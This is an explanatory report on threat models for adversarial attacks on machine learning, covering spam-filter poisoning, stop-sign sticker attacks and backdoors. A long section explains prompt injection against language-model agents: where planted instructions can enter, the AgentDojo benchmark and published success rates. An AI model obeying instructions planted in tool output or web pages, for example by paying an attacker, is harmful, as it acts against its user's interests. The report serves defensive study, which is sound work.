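# Threat Models for Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning: Attack Surface, Attacker Capability and Attack Budget

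## What a threat model states and why attacks need one

A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about an attacker: what the attacker wants, where the attacker can act on a system, what the attacker can see and change, and what budget the attacker has. The term comes from computer security. It matters just as much for machine learning, where software learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, because an attacker can also tamper with the examples.

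We can't say whether a spam filter is secure until we specify the attacker. Suppose an operator builds a filter from old emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and two people want to get an advertisement past it. The outsider can only reword the advertisement. The insider can reword it too, but he also helps with the labelling, so he can mark old spam as legitimate before the operator builds the filter. If the operator tests thousands of reworded advertisements and the filter stops them all, that is decent evidence that it will stop the outsider but almost no evidence that it will stop the insider, because every test used a filter built from honest labels.

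Some attackers can add training examples but cannot control their labels. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer whose mail ends up among a filter's training examples. He wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" So he first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which someone correctly labels as legitimate. A filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell the two messages apart.

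The same authors measured how far a little influence over the training examples goes. They trained the spam filter SpamBayes on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, 1% of which were attack emails. These were all correctly labelled as spam, but they contained ordinary words that the filter then treated as signs of spam. In the strongest version of the attack, the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised as legitimate fell from 97% to 4.6%, while the share of spam that it labelled as spam rose from 80% to 100%. A weaker version, which used the words of an English dictionary, reduced the share of legitimate mail recognised to 66%. The attack therefore helps an attacker who wants to stop people from getting their mail, but hinders one who wants to get spam delivered.

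### Models and the main attacks on them

A spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives each input as a list of numbers called features, each of which might record whether a certain word occurs. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the outputs fit the training examples. At inference, the operator applies the trained model to new inputs.

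Many classifiers compute a score first and then compare it with a threshold. The simplest have the form

$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the list of features, $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. Imagine a toy filter in which "prize" has weight 3, "free" has weight 2, every other word has weight 0, and $b = -1$. It blocks any email that scores zero or more. An email containing both words scores $3 + 2 - 1 = 4$, and the filter blocks it.

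The gradient of the score is the list of rates at which the score moves as each feature moves, so it shows an attacker which changes pay best. For the toy filter the gradient is just the list of weights, and "prize" is the word to replace first. For a neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next, but anyone who holds the parameters can compute it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, wrote the attacker's problem as an optimisation:

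$$\min_{x} \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the email the spammer wants to send, $d$ measures how far the altered version is from it, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance allowed. In spam filtering, $d$ could count altered words, because a spammer who alters too many no longer has an advertisement. If the attacker can replace only one word, the lowest score they can reach against the toy filter is 1, and the filter still blocks the email. With two replacements, the score drops to −1 and the email gets through. The filter, the email and the attacker's knowledge are the same in both cases, so the attack's success depends on whether $d_{\max}$ is 1 or 2.

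Such a numerical limit on an attack is called an attack budget. A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows under a stated measure of distance. A query budget is the maximum number of times the attacker may submit an input to the target and observe the response. Budgets can also limit computing power, money or the number of tampered training examples.

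The altered email is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker designs to make a model make a mistake. An evasion attack manipulates a model's inputs after training, and it is the only kind of attack the outsider can attempt. A poisoning attack manipulates the training data or the training process. Both the insider and the watch seller can do that.

Attackers may also want information instead of errors. In model extraction, the attacker recovers a model's parameters or builds a working copy, typically by submitting many inputs and recording the outputs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that extraction is often a step toward another attack. An attacker with a good copy can compute gradients on it to use in that later attack.

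Threat models for language models need two more terms, jailbreak and prompt injection. A language model continues a text by predicting the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers usually train such models further to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input by which a user makes the model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The difference matters for the threat model because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but may well be the victim of a prompt injection. For example, a user may ask an assistant to summarise the day's email when one of the senders has hidden instructions in a message.

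### How researchers came to classify attackers

In 2004 and 2005, before there was a general scheme for classifying attacks, Wittel and Wu, and Lowd and Meek, published attacks on spam filters that padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the first such scheme, which sorted attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory attacks, which probe or exploit the trained model. Specificity ranges from attacks on one particular input to attacks on any input that will do. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which get hostile inputs through, from availability attacks, which cause errors that make the system unusable. Two options on each axis give eight classes of attack.

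The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues kept the axes and added a formal game. The defender first picks a learning procedure. In the exploratory game, the attacker (the outsider) then picks a procedure for producing the inputs on which the classifier will run. In the causative game, the attacker (the insider) also picks one for producing the training data. The paper defines a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities".

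Causative attacks are what most people now call poisoning. "Exploratory" is broader than evasion, since it also covers attempts to learn about the model.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which grew out of a 2010 talk, added a discussion of what limits attackers in particular applications. Biggio and colleagues then described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and raised the attacker's limit, $d_{\max}$, step by step to see how each classifier performed. They tested one attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier and another who knew only its type and features and had to train a substitute on similar data. A designer can learn from such tests that one classifier survives two altered words and another survives ten, which an eight-class scheme for categorizing attacks cannot show.

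### One fact under different headings

Later authors also described threat models under a list of headings, but their lists differed. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), divides a threat model into three parts. The attack surface is where an adversary can interfere between the raw data and the system's final action. Capabilities are "the actions and information the adversary has at their disposal". Goals concern the confidentiality of the model or its data, the privacy of the people in the data, the integrity of the outputs, and the availability of the system.

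Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, instead list goals, knowledge and capabilities, the same three elements as in the paper by Biggio and colleagues. They leave out the attack surface because their paper advises people who test defences against adversarial examples, where the point of attack is already fixed. Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, catalogue attacks on every sort of system and sort them by type of system, stage of the life cycle, goals, capabilities and knowledge.

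These differences in layout matter because many facts about an attacker fit under more than one heading. Papers often differ in where they put query access (the ability to submit inputs to a model and see its outputs) and the ability to read the training data.

| Work | Headings | Query access | Reading the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues (2010) | motivation, capabilities | capabilities | capabilities |
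| Biggio and colleagues | goal, knowledge, capability | knowledge | knowledge |
| Papernot and colleagues | attack surface, capabilities, goals | capabilities | capabilities |
| Carlini and colleagues | goals, knowledge, capabilities | knowledge | knowledge |
| Vassilev and colleagues | system type, stage, goals, capabilities, knowledge | capabilities | knowledge |

Even the last row is a simplification, because Vassilev and colleagues list query access as a capability and also mention it under knowledge, when they define black-box attacks.

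Two papers can both limit the attacker's "capabilities" to small changes of the input, yet one may rule out queries while the other allows a million of them under a different heading. The parts of an attack budget can also fall under different headings. Carlini and colleagues put the size of a perturbation under capabilities and the number of queries under knowledge.

Familiar labels are also used inconsistently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box when the adversary has some information about the model or its training data, while Carlini and colleagues reserve the term for complete knowledge. An attack by someone who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters is therefore white-box under the first definition but not the second, and Vassilev and colleagues would call it grey-box.

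In this report, a threat model states a goal, an attack surface, an attacker capability and an attack budget. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker could act on a system or draw information from it, and an attack vector is the route one attack takes through that surface. Attacker capability covers what the attacker knows and can see of the system, and what they can change. The attack budget is the set of numerical limits on the attack. For query access, the interface is a point on the attack surface, the ability to submit inputs and read the responses is a capability, and the number of submissions allowed is the query budget. "White-box" means full knowledge of the model and its defence, and "black-box" means access only to the model's inputs and outputs.

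### Which threat models can be ranked

A threat model permits some attacks and forbids others, whatever headings an author uses to describe it. It can therefore be treated as the set of attacks it permits.

For a given system and attacker's goal, an attack is a complete plan that specifies which inputs to submit, which training examples to alter, and what to do next depending on what the system returns. The threat model permits a set $T$ of such plans. The system is secure against $T$ if no plan in $T$ reaches the goal.

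Now take a second threat model $S$ that permits only some of those plans, so that $S \subseteq T$. If the system is secure against $T$, it is also secure against $S$, because every plan in $S$ is in $T$ and no plan in $T$ succeeds. For the same reason, an attack plan that succeeds under the narrower threat model $S$ also breaks the system under $T$.

A defense that works against an outsider does not necessarily work against an insider, who can carry out all of the outsider's attacks and others besides. For example, a filter that stops every rewording may still fail if an insider puts a few false labels in its training data.

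An attacker's knowledge also affects which attacks are possible, because a plan can depend on what the attacker sees. An attacker who has the parameters can ignore them, so every black-box plan is also open to a white-box attacker with the same budgets and the same ability to make changes. Carlini and colleagues can therefore recommend white-box evaluation as covering both cases, since white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, "but not the other way around". In an example from network security by Papernot and colleagues, an insider who has the intrusion detector's model is strictly stronger than an eavesdropper who has only records of the traffic, even though the attack surface is the same.

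Some goals can also be ranked. Making a model classify an image of a cat as a truck is harder than making it give any wrong answer, and an attacker who achieves the first has also achieved the second. A model that never errs under any permitted change is therefore safe from both. Getting spam delivered and getting legitimate mail blocked can't be ranked this way, as the SpamBayes figures showed.

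The ordering carries over to the numbers researchers report. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A larger budget allows more perturbations, so increasing it can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it. Attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches within the budget. For the best possible attack, this rate can only rise or stay level as the budget grows.

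All this holds for the best attack in each set, which researchers usually can't compute, so they estimate robust accuracy with the strongest attacks they have. These estimates can come out in the wrong order. Some defences scramble a model's gradients, and a white-box attack that follows those gradients then fails where an attack that uses only queries succeeds. If a white-box attack succeeds less often than a black-box one, the white-box attack is probably poor, since the white-box attacker could have run the same queries. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed against the specific defence under test.

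Often neither attacker's set of possible plans contains the other's. Suppose the spam story also includes a clerk who can mislabel old emails but has no say in the wording of the advertisement. The clerk and the outsider each have plans that the other lacks. A filter could be secure against either one and not the other, so the two can't be ranked by strength.

Carlini and colleagues imagine an image classifier with a defence that is claimed to withstand any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.5, and an attack that succeeds with an $\ell_\infty$ norm below 0.1. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 0.09 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the $\ell_2$ norm is $0.09 \times \sqrt{3072}$,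 or about 5, far over 1.5. Changing just one value by 0.5 stays within the $\ell_2$ limit but exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Carlini and colleagues say that an $\ell_\infty$ attack whose changes exceed the $\ell_2$ limit is worth knowing about but does not refute the defence, because the claim did not cover such changes.

Testing against unranked attackers one at a time covers each of them, but not an attacker who combines their powers. In the toy filter, the outsider can replace one word, which can lower the score only to 1, so the filter blocks the email. The clerk's false labels can lower the weight of "prize" from 3 to 1.5 and the weight of "free" from 2 to 0.5. The unaltered email then scores $1.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 1$, and the filter still blocks it. The insider can both lower the weights and replace "prize", which brings the score to $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and the filter lets the advertisement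 through.

Backdoor attacks are a real example. The attacker poisons the training data so that a chosen pattern, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, triggers a chosen output, and later adds that pattern to the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. Testing a model separately against poisoned training data and altered inputs does not test it against a backdoor.

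## The attack surface: where an attacker can act

Most attackers, unlike those who plant and trigger a backdoor, can reach only one part of a system, and their options depend on which part. Papernot and colleagues map these options by following data through a system, from an object or event in the world to the action the system takes. They apply this to a car that recognises traffic signs and to a network intrusion detector.

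| Stage | Traffic-sign recognition | Network intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|
| Object or event | traffic sign | attack traffic |
| Sensor | camera | packet capture on a network card |
| Digital representation | image file | log of captured packets |
| Features, after pre-processing | array of pixel values between 0 and 1 | packet headers and flow metadata |
| Model output | probability of each class of sign | probability of an attack |
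| Action | braking | shutting down infrastructure |

### From the object to the action

At the first stage, the attacker doesn't need access to any of the system's computers. Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign, and anyone who can send traffic to a network can influence what the detector receives. But the attacker has no control over the later stages, so the camera may photograph the sticker at dusk, from the side or through rain.

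An attacker can also target the sensor. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with a pattern of dots that is placed on the camera. One sticker affects everything the camera sees, so the attacker doesn't have to visit each sign to tamper with it, but does need access to the car. On a network, an intruder might similarly send so much traffic that the network card misses some packets, including the ones that matter.

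Once the image is a file, an attacker inside the car's computer can change individual pixels by amounts too small for a printer to reproduce or a camera to pick up. Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes this kind of access. The equivalent attack on the network is deleting entries from the packet log.

Pre-processing turns the file into the numbers that the model receives. For the car, this includes cropping and resizing. An attacker who knows how the software resizes pictures can make one that looks harmless at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk. For the network detector, pre-processing keeps only packet headers (addresses, ports and so on) and flow metadata, such as how much data passed between two machines. Two connections that match on these features give the model the same input, even if one carries an attack in its contents.

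An attacker who can overwrite the model's stored parameters can replace the model. Read access alone doesn't allow this, but it lets the attacker compute gradients and use them to design an adversarial input, such as a sticker or a network packet.

At the last two stages, an attacker has little reason to use machine learning. If they can write to the connection between the model and the brakes, they can send "speed limit" instead of "stop", however robust the model is. An attacker may also want to trigger the system's normal response. If an alarm shuts down part of the network, someone who wants that shutdown only has to send traffic that looks like an attack.

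Papernot and colleagues therefore treat a secure model as necessary but not sufficient for a secure system. The points an operator has to worry about depend on whom the operator trusts. They distinguish data owners, system providers, consumers of the service and outsiders, and the operator may trust each fully, partly or not at all. A car maker might trust its mechanics with the camera and the braking system, but it has to assume that any passer-by can touch a road sign.

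### The training side

The attack surface also includes everything that goes into building the model. Training data often comes from people the developer doesn't know. Spam filters learn from mail that spammers send, and language models learn from web pages that anyone can publish. A system that keeps learning after its release stays exposed for as long as it runs, because each input may become a training example. Papernot and colleagues note that attacks of this kind have appeared in spam filtering and network intrusion detection. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, an attacker can tamper with the system's environment.

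An attacker can also tamper with the labels. Many developers pay outside workers to label their data, and any of those workers can do what the insider did with old spam. The examples set aside to test the finished model are also a target, because someone who controls them can hide the damage.

Many developers also skip most of the training by downloading the parameters of an existing model, usually called its weights, and adapting them to their own task. Whoever published the weights may have put a backdoor in them, and some file formats for weights can run code on the computer that opens them. An attacker could also tamper with the learning algorithm through the code libraries that a developer uses for training. Papernot and colleagues call such tampering "logic corruption" and rank it as the strongest attack on training, above adding or altering examples. Whoever runs the hardware used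 for training or running a model may be able to copy the weights or change them in memory.

Points of attack that belong to other companies are easy to leave out of a threat model. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can control who submits scans to the model, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the training scans or where the vendor got the starting weights.

### Stickers on stop signs

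*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed what an attacker can do from the first stage of the pipeline. The attacker can alter a road sign but can't touch the car's systems, and knows the classifier's architecture and weights.

This attacker has to settle on a sticker before the camera takes any pictures, so one pattern has to work from many distances and angles. It also has to stay on the sign, because the attacker can't control the background, and a printer has to be able to produce its colours. Eykholt and colleagues put all of this into one optimisation:

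$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the sign's appearance, and the mask $M_x$, made of zeros and ones, confines it to chosen areas of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ weights it against the other terms. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is an average over many images $x_i$ of the sign, including real photographs taken under different conditions and synthetic variations. For each image, $T_i$ moves and turns the pattern to match the position of the sign, and $J$ measures how far the output of the classifier $f_\theta$ is from the attacker's chosen class $y^*$.

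The researchers trained their main classifier on 17 common American road signs, and it reached 91% accuracy on test images. They then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of angle and distance (5 to 40 feet). The classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" all 15 times. Graffiti-shaped stickers produced that label in only two thirds of the positions. The researchers also filmed the sign with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. The black and white stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames, while the classifier recognised a stop sign without stickers in every frame. Against a second classifier, similar stickers worked from 80% of the fixed positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

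These tests left out the step in which a car finds the sign in the camera image, because the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they used a partly random crop instead, the first classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer 70% of the time and the second 60%. Counting any wrong answer, the two classifiers failed 90% and 100% of the time, which may be bad enough for a stop sign.

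A detector is software that locates objects in a picture as well as naming them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu et al., 2017) found that the attack did not carry over to the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method fooled a detector. The early result was real, but it came from a classifier that was given a neatly cropped sign, and nobody had yet shown what would happen in a car.

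### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on cars that people can buy. Their attacker doesn't know the car's sign-recognition model, so he or she designs stickers against a publicly available model, called a surrogate, and hopes they also work on the car.

The team chose three published attacks that had already transferred from one academic model to another in physical tests, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. In the same set-up, two rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals and one did better. The team then tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four 2023 and 2024 car models. One car could recognise both signs and the other three could recognise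 only one each, which gave five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two surrogate models made 30 combinations. For each combination, the team drove past the altered sign three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

The attacks hid the sign in 2 of the 30 combinations, or 6.67%, and in those two they worked on all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks moved from one academic model to another. Those rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work on a car. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest rate at 18.9%, accounted for one of the two successes.

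Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car model, so the average probably understates the risk to that model's buyers. The failures are also less certain than they look, because an attack that works 30% of the time will fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That looks too generous, because they count every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands and none from the fifth.

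Wang and colleagues also found that later stages of the pipeline can store a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed it. They call this spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there.

A car has several chances to detect a sign as it approaches, which makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose it has ten chances, and an attack fools the model at each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. To hide the sign, the attack has to work all ten times, which happens with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A false sign only has to be detected once, so even an attack that fools the model one time in ten will produce one with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

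When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to allow for memorisation, some that had success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measures fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They suggest that memorisation may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on real cars. It can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without memorisation resisted every attack and both successes were against a car that has it.

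### The surface of a language-model agent

An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The model receives a request, calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next action. This makes the pipeline a loop, because each action changes the input to the next step.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) redraws the pipeline in a similar way for other systems that plan. It surveys systems, such as robots, that predict the consequences of their actions before they act. Its pipeline has six stages, and it cites a published attack at each one. Two of the stages, one for state and memory and one for feedback, are absent from the traffic-sign pipeline of Papernot and colleagues. An error at either can carry over into later decisions.

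A language-model agent takes in text at many points, and different people can write at each of them:

- The user prompt comes from the user, who may have copied part of it from somewhere else.
- Retrieved documents come from a collection that the agent searches, so anyone who can add a file to the collection can put text in front of the model, provided that the search picks that file.
- A web page may contain text from its owner, an advertiser or someone who left a comment.
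- Tool output includes whatever the tool fetches, such as an email from a stranger or a calendar invitation.
- A tool description tells the model what a tool does and when to use it. The maker of the tool writes it, and the model may read it even if it never calls the tool.
- Stored memory holds notes from earlier sessions. An attacker who gets the agent to save a false note can affect later sessions, long after the original web page or email has gone.

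Developers can mark which parts of the input come from the user and train the model to give those parts priority, but the model still has to read the rest to do its job.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions, for instance to override the rules an operator has set for a customer-service assistant. In *indirect* prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues named in 2023, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material the system will later read.

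A direct attacker sees each reply and can try again, but generally gets only what their own account allows. An indirect attacker often doesn't know what the user will ask for and may never see the reply, but if the attack works, the agent acts with the user's permissions. An indirect attack can also reach many people at once. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) points out that a single text planted on a public page can affect any agent that reads it.

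The damage an attacker can do depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only summarise a page will at worst give a bad summary. In a post on browser agents, Anthropic lists opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files among the actions an attacker could exploit. The system card singles out agents that can both read private data and take actions for the user, since an attacker can use the first ability to get the data and the second to send it out.

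### How AgentDojo tests for injection

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a widely used test of indirect injection. The agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency or a bank. Each setting has its own ordinary jobs for the agent, 97 across all four, and its own attacker goals, such as a payment to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs the jobs with the attacker goals from the same setting, which gives 629 test cases.

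In each case, the attacker's text sits in data that a tool returns while the agent works. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the text might be in the bill. After the run, a program checks the state of the simulated bank or mailbox to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it also paid the attacker. No person or language model has to judge whether the agent's reply looks suspicious.

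AgentDojo reports how many jobs the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. All three matter, because an agent that refused to read any tool output would be safe from these attacks but nearly useless. The attacker can write only to tool output, not to the user's instructions, the tool descriptions or the agent's memory, so a good score is not evidence that an agent can withstand a malicious tool maker.

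### What developers report by surface

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The technology news site VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures from the first half of 2026. Anthropic gave results for Claude Opus 4.8 in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Comparing success rates across surfaces therefore means relying mostly on Anthropic's tests of its own models.

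Those tests show large differences between surfaces. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, none of 200 attempts worked in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two figures are probably the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, because they equal 11/14 and 8/14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios.

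The July system card for Claude Opus 5 has results from two main sources. The first is a benchmark of 1,130 indirect injection attacks from a public competition, spread over 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. The security company Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers, and British and American government institutes. The second is Gray Swan's automated attacker, which makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The figures below are for models that reason at length before they answer, and the Claude models ran without additional safeguards.

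| Model | Benchmark, 1 attempt | Benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding, successful attempts | Coding, scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not stated | 2.6% | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not stated | 5.9% | 0.31% | 7 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not stated | 16.5% | not tested | not tested |
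| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | not tested | not tested |

Sonnet 5 does slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark, but in the coding test, attacks succeeded more than 20 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. A buyer who looked only at the benchmark would think the two were about equally safe.

The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but they broke nearly a third of the scenarios. The per-attempt rate is closer to the risk from an attacker who gets one try, and the per-scenario rate is closer to the risk from one who can keep trying. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually can't practise on the exact deployment they want to attack and may get caught if they try too often. However, the attacker was tuned against older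 models, not Opus 5, which makes the test easier on the model in that respect.

In the computer-use test, 0.54% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Anthropic also offers probes, which inspect a tool's output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. These lowered the rate to 0.25%. In the coding test, they cut the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4. But for Mythos 5 that number rose from 8 to 11 with the probes on, so small differences in these counts probably don't mean much.

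Browser agents have also become more resistant to prompt injection. Late in 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, and 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. An early set of safeguards reduced the rate only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero over 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

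The comparison with other companies' models is rougher because Anthropic tested them through their public interfaces, which may or may not include safeguards, and because the benchmark contains only attacks that had worked on several models. Even if no attack succeeds in a fixed set of scenarios, a better attacker might. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made this point about another test in which 6,000 attempts failed. He accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

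### Measuring an attack surface

Security engineers would like to put a number on the attack surface, so that they can tell whether a new version of a program is more exposed than the old one. Manadhata and Wing proposed a way to do this for ordinary software in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They count three kinds of resource that an attacker could use to send data into a system or get data out of it: methods, which are the program's callable functions; channels, such as network connections; and untrusted data items, such as files that outsiders can write. Each resource counts for more if an attacker could do more damage with it, and for less if it takes more effort to reach. With $M$, $C$ and $I$ as the sets of methods, channels and data items, the measurement is a list of three sums:

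$$\left\langle \sum_{m\in M}\frac{\text{damage}(m)}{\text{effort}(m)},\;\; \sum_{c\in C}\frac{\text{damage}(c)}{\text{effort}(c)},\;\; \sum_{d\in I}\frac{\text{damage}(d)}{\text{effort}(d)} \right\rangle$$

A method's damage score depends on the privileges it runs with, and its effort score depends on the access rights a caller needs. Suppose a server has two methods. The first runs with full administrator rights (damage 5), and anyone can call it (effort 1). The second runs with ordinary rights (damage 3) and requires a login (effort 3). Their damage-to-effort ratios add up to $5/1 + 3/3 = 6$. If the owner requires a login for the first method too, the total falls to $5/3 + 3/3$, or about 2.7.

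The calculation doesn't require anyone to know of a flaw in the code. That is its main appeal for ordinary software, but it is a problem for learned models. Two image classifiers with the same interface get the same score even if a tiny perturbation fools only one of them, because each has one method that anyone can call with the same privileges. A coding agent that runs on Opus 4.8 would also get the same score as one that runs on Opus 5 if both had the same tools and permissions, even though injections succeeded more than ten times as often against Opus 4.8.

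Effort is the hardest part to estimate. On an ordinary server, the access rules determine it, because a person without a password can't call a protected method. On an agent, the author of a web page has no right to call the email tool but may be able to get the model to call it. How much effort that takes depends on the model's training, and the only way to find out is to attack the model. The estimate goes out of date when someone finds a better attack.

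The sums also treat each resource separately. An agent that can both read private files and send messages is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. The metric just adds the two contributions, so it doesn't count any extra danger from combining them.

It's also unclear what belongs in the three sets. Any object that might pass in front of a car's camera is an untrusted input, and so is any web page that ended up in a language model's training data, perhaps years before the system was finished. The metric works better on the ordinary software around a model. An engineer can list an agent's tools, remove the ones it doesn't need and require the user's approval for payments. These steps limit what a prompt injection can do, even if nobody knows how likely the model is to follow it.

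## What the attacker can see

Two attackers who reach a system at the same point may see very different amounts of it. The earlier toy spam filter gives "prize" a weight of 3 and "free" a weight of 2, and blocks any email that scores zero or more. A spammer who can send it test emails tries the full advertisement, a version without "prize", and a version without "free". If the filter returns scores, he sees 4, 1 and 2, and can work out both weights. If it returns only "blocked" or "delivered", he sees "blocked" all three times and learns very little.

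Researchers often rank this kind of knowledge in levels, each with its own typical attack.

| What the attacker sees | Typical attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing of the target | Design the input against a substitute model and hope that it transfers |
| The final output only | Search along the decision boundary, where the output changes |
| The output with scores | Estimate the gradient from the scores |
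| The gradients and weights | Compute the gradient directly |
| The training data and the defence as well | Adapt the attack to the defence |

Each level usually also allows the attacks above it in the table. The last row is a partial exception, because an attacker may know a model's training data but be unable to query the model.

### Attacks without access

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by what the attacker knows. Its example of the lowest level of access is a malware author who can't submit files to the victim's malware detector. This attacker can try a transfer attack from a substitute model, as in the sticker attacks on commercial cars. The attack works if the two models make similar mistakes.

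Attackers can improve their chances by designing the example against several substitute models at once. They can also shift or resize the image while designing it, so that the result depends less on one model's quirks.

An attacker who can see only the substitute models will find it hard to know when to stop a transfer attack. Suya and colleagues ran transfer attacks for much longer than usual and tested the examples on the target after every step. The examples fooled the substitutes almost immediately, but their success rate against the target kept rising long after that, in one attack from below 20% to nearly 80%. An attacker who could see only the substitutes would probably have stopped too early. But when the target was a model trained to resist adversarial examples, success against it peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack kept improving against the substitutes. The researchers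 could identify the best stopping point only because they had access to the target.

### Searching with labels alone

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photo of a cat as "truck", and the classifier returns only its top label. Small changes to the photo all produce the answer "cat", so the attacker can't tell which of them help.

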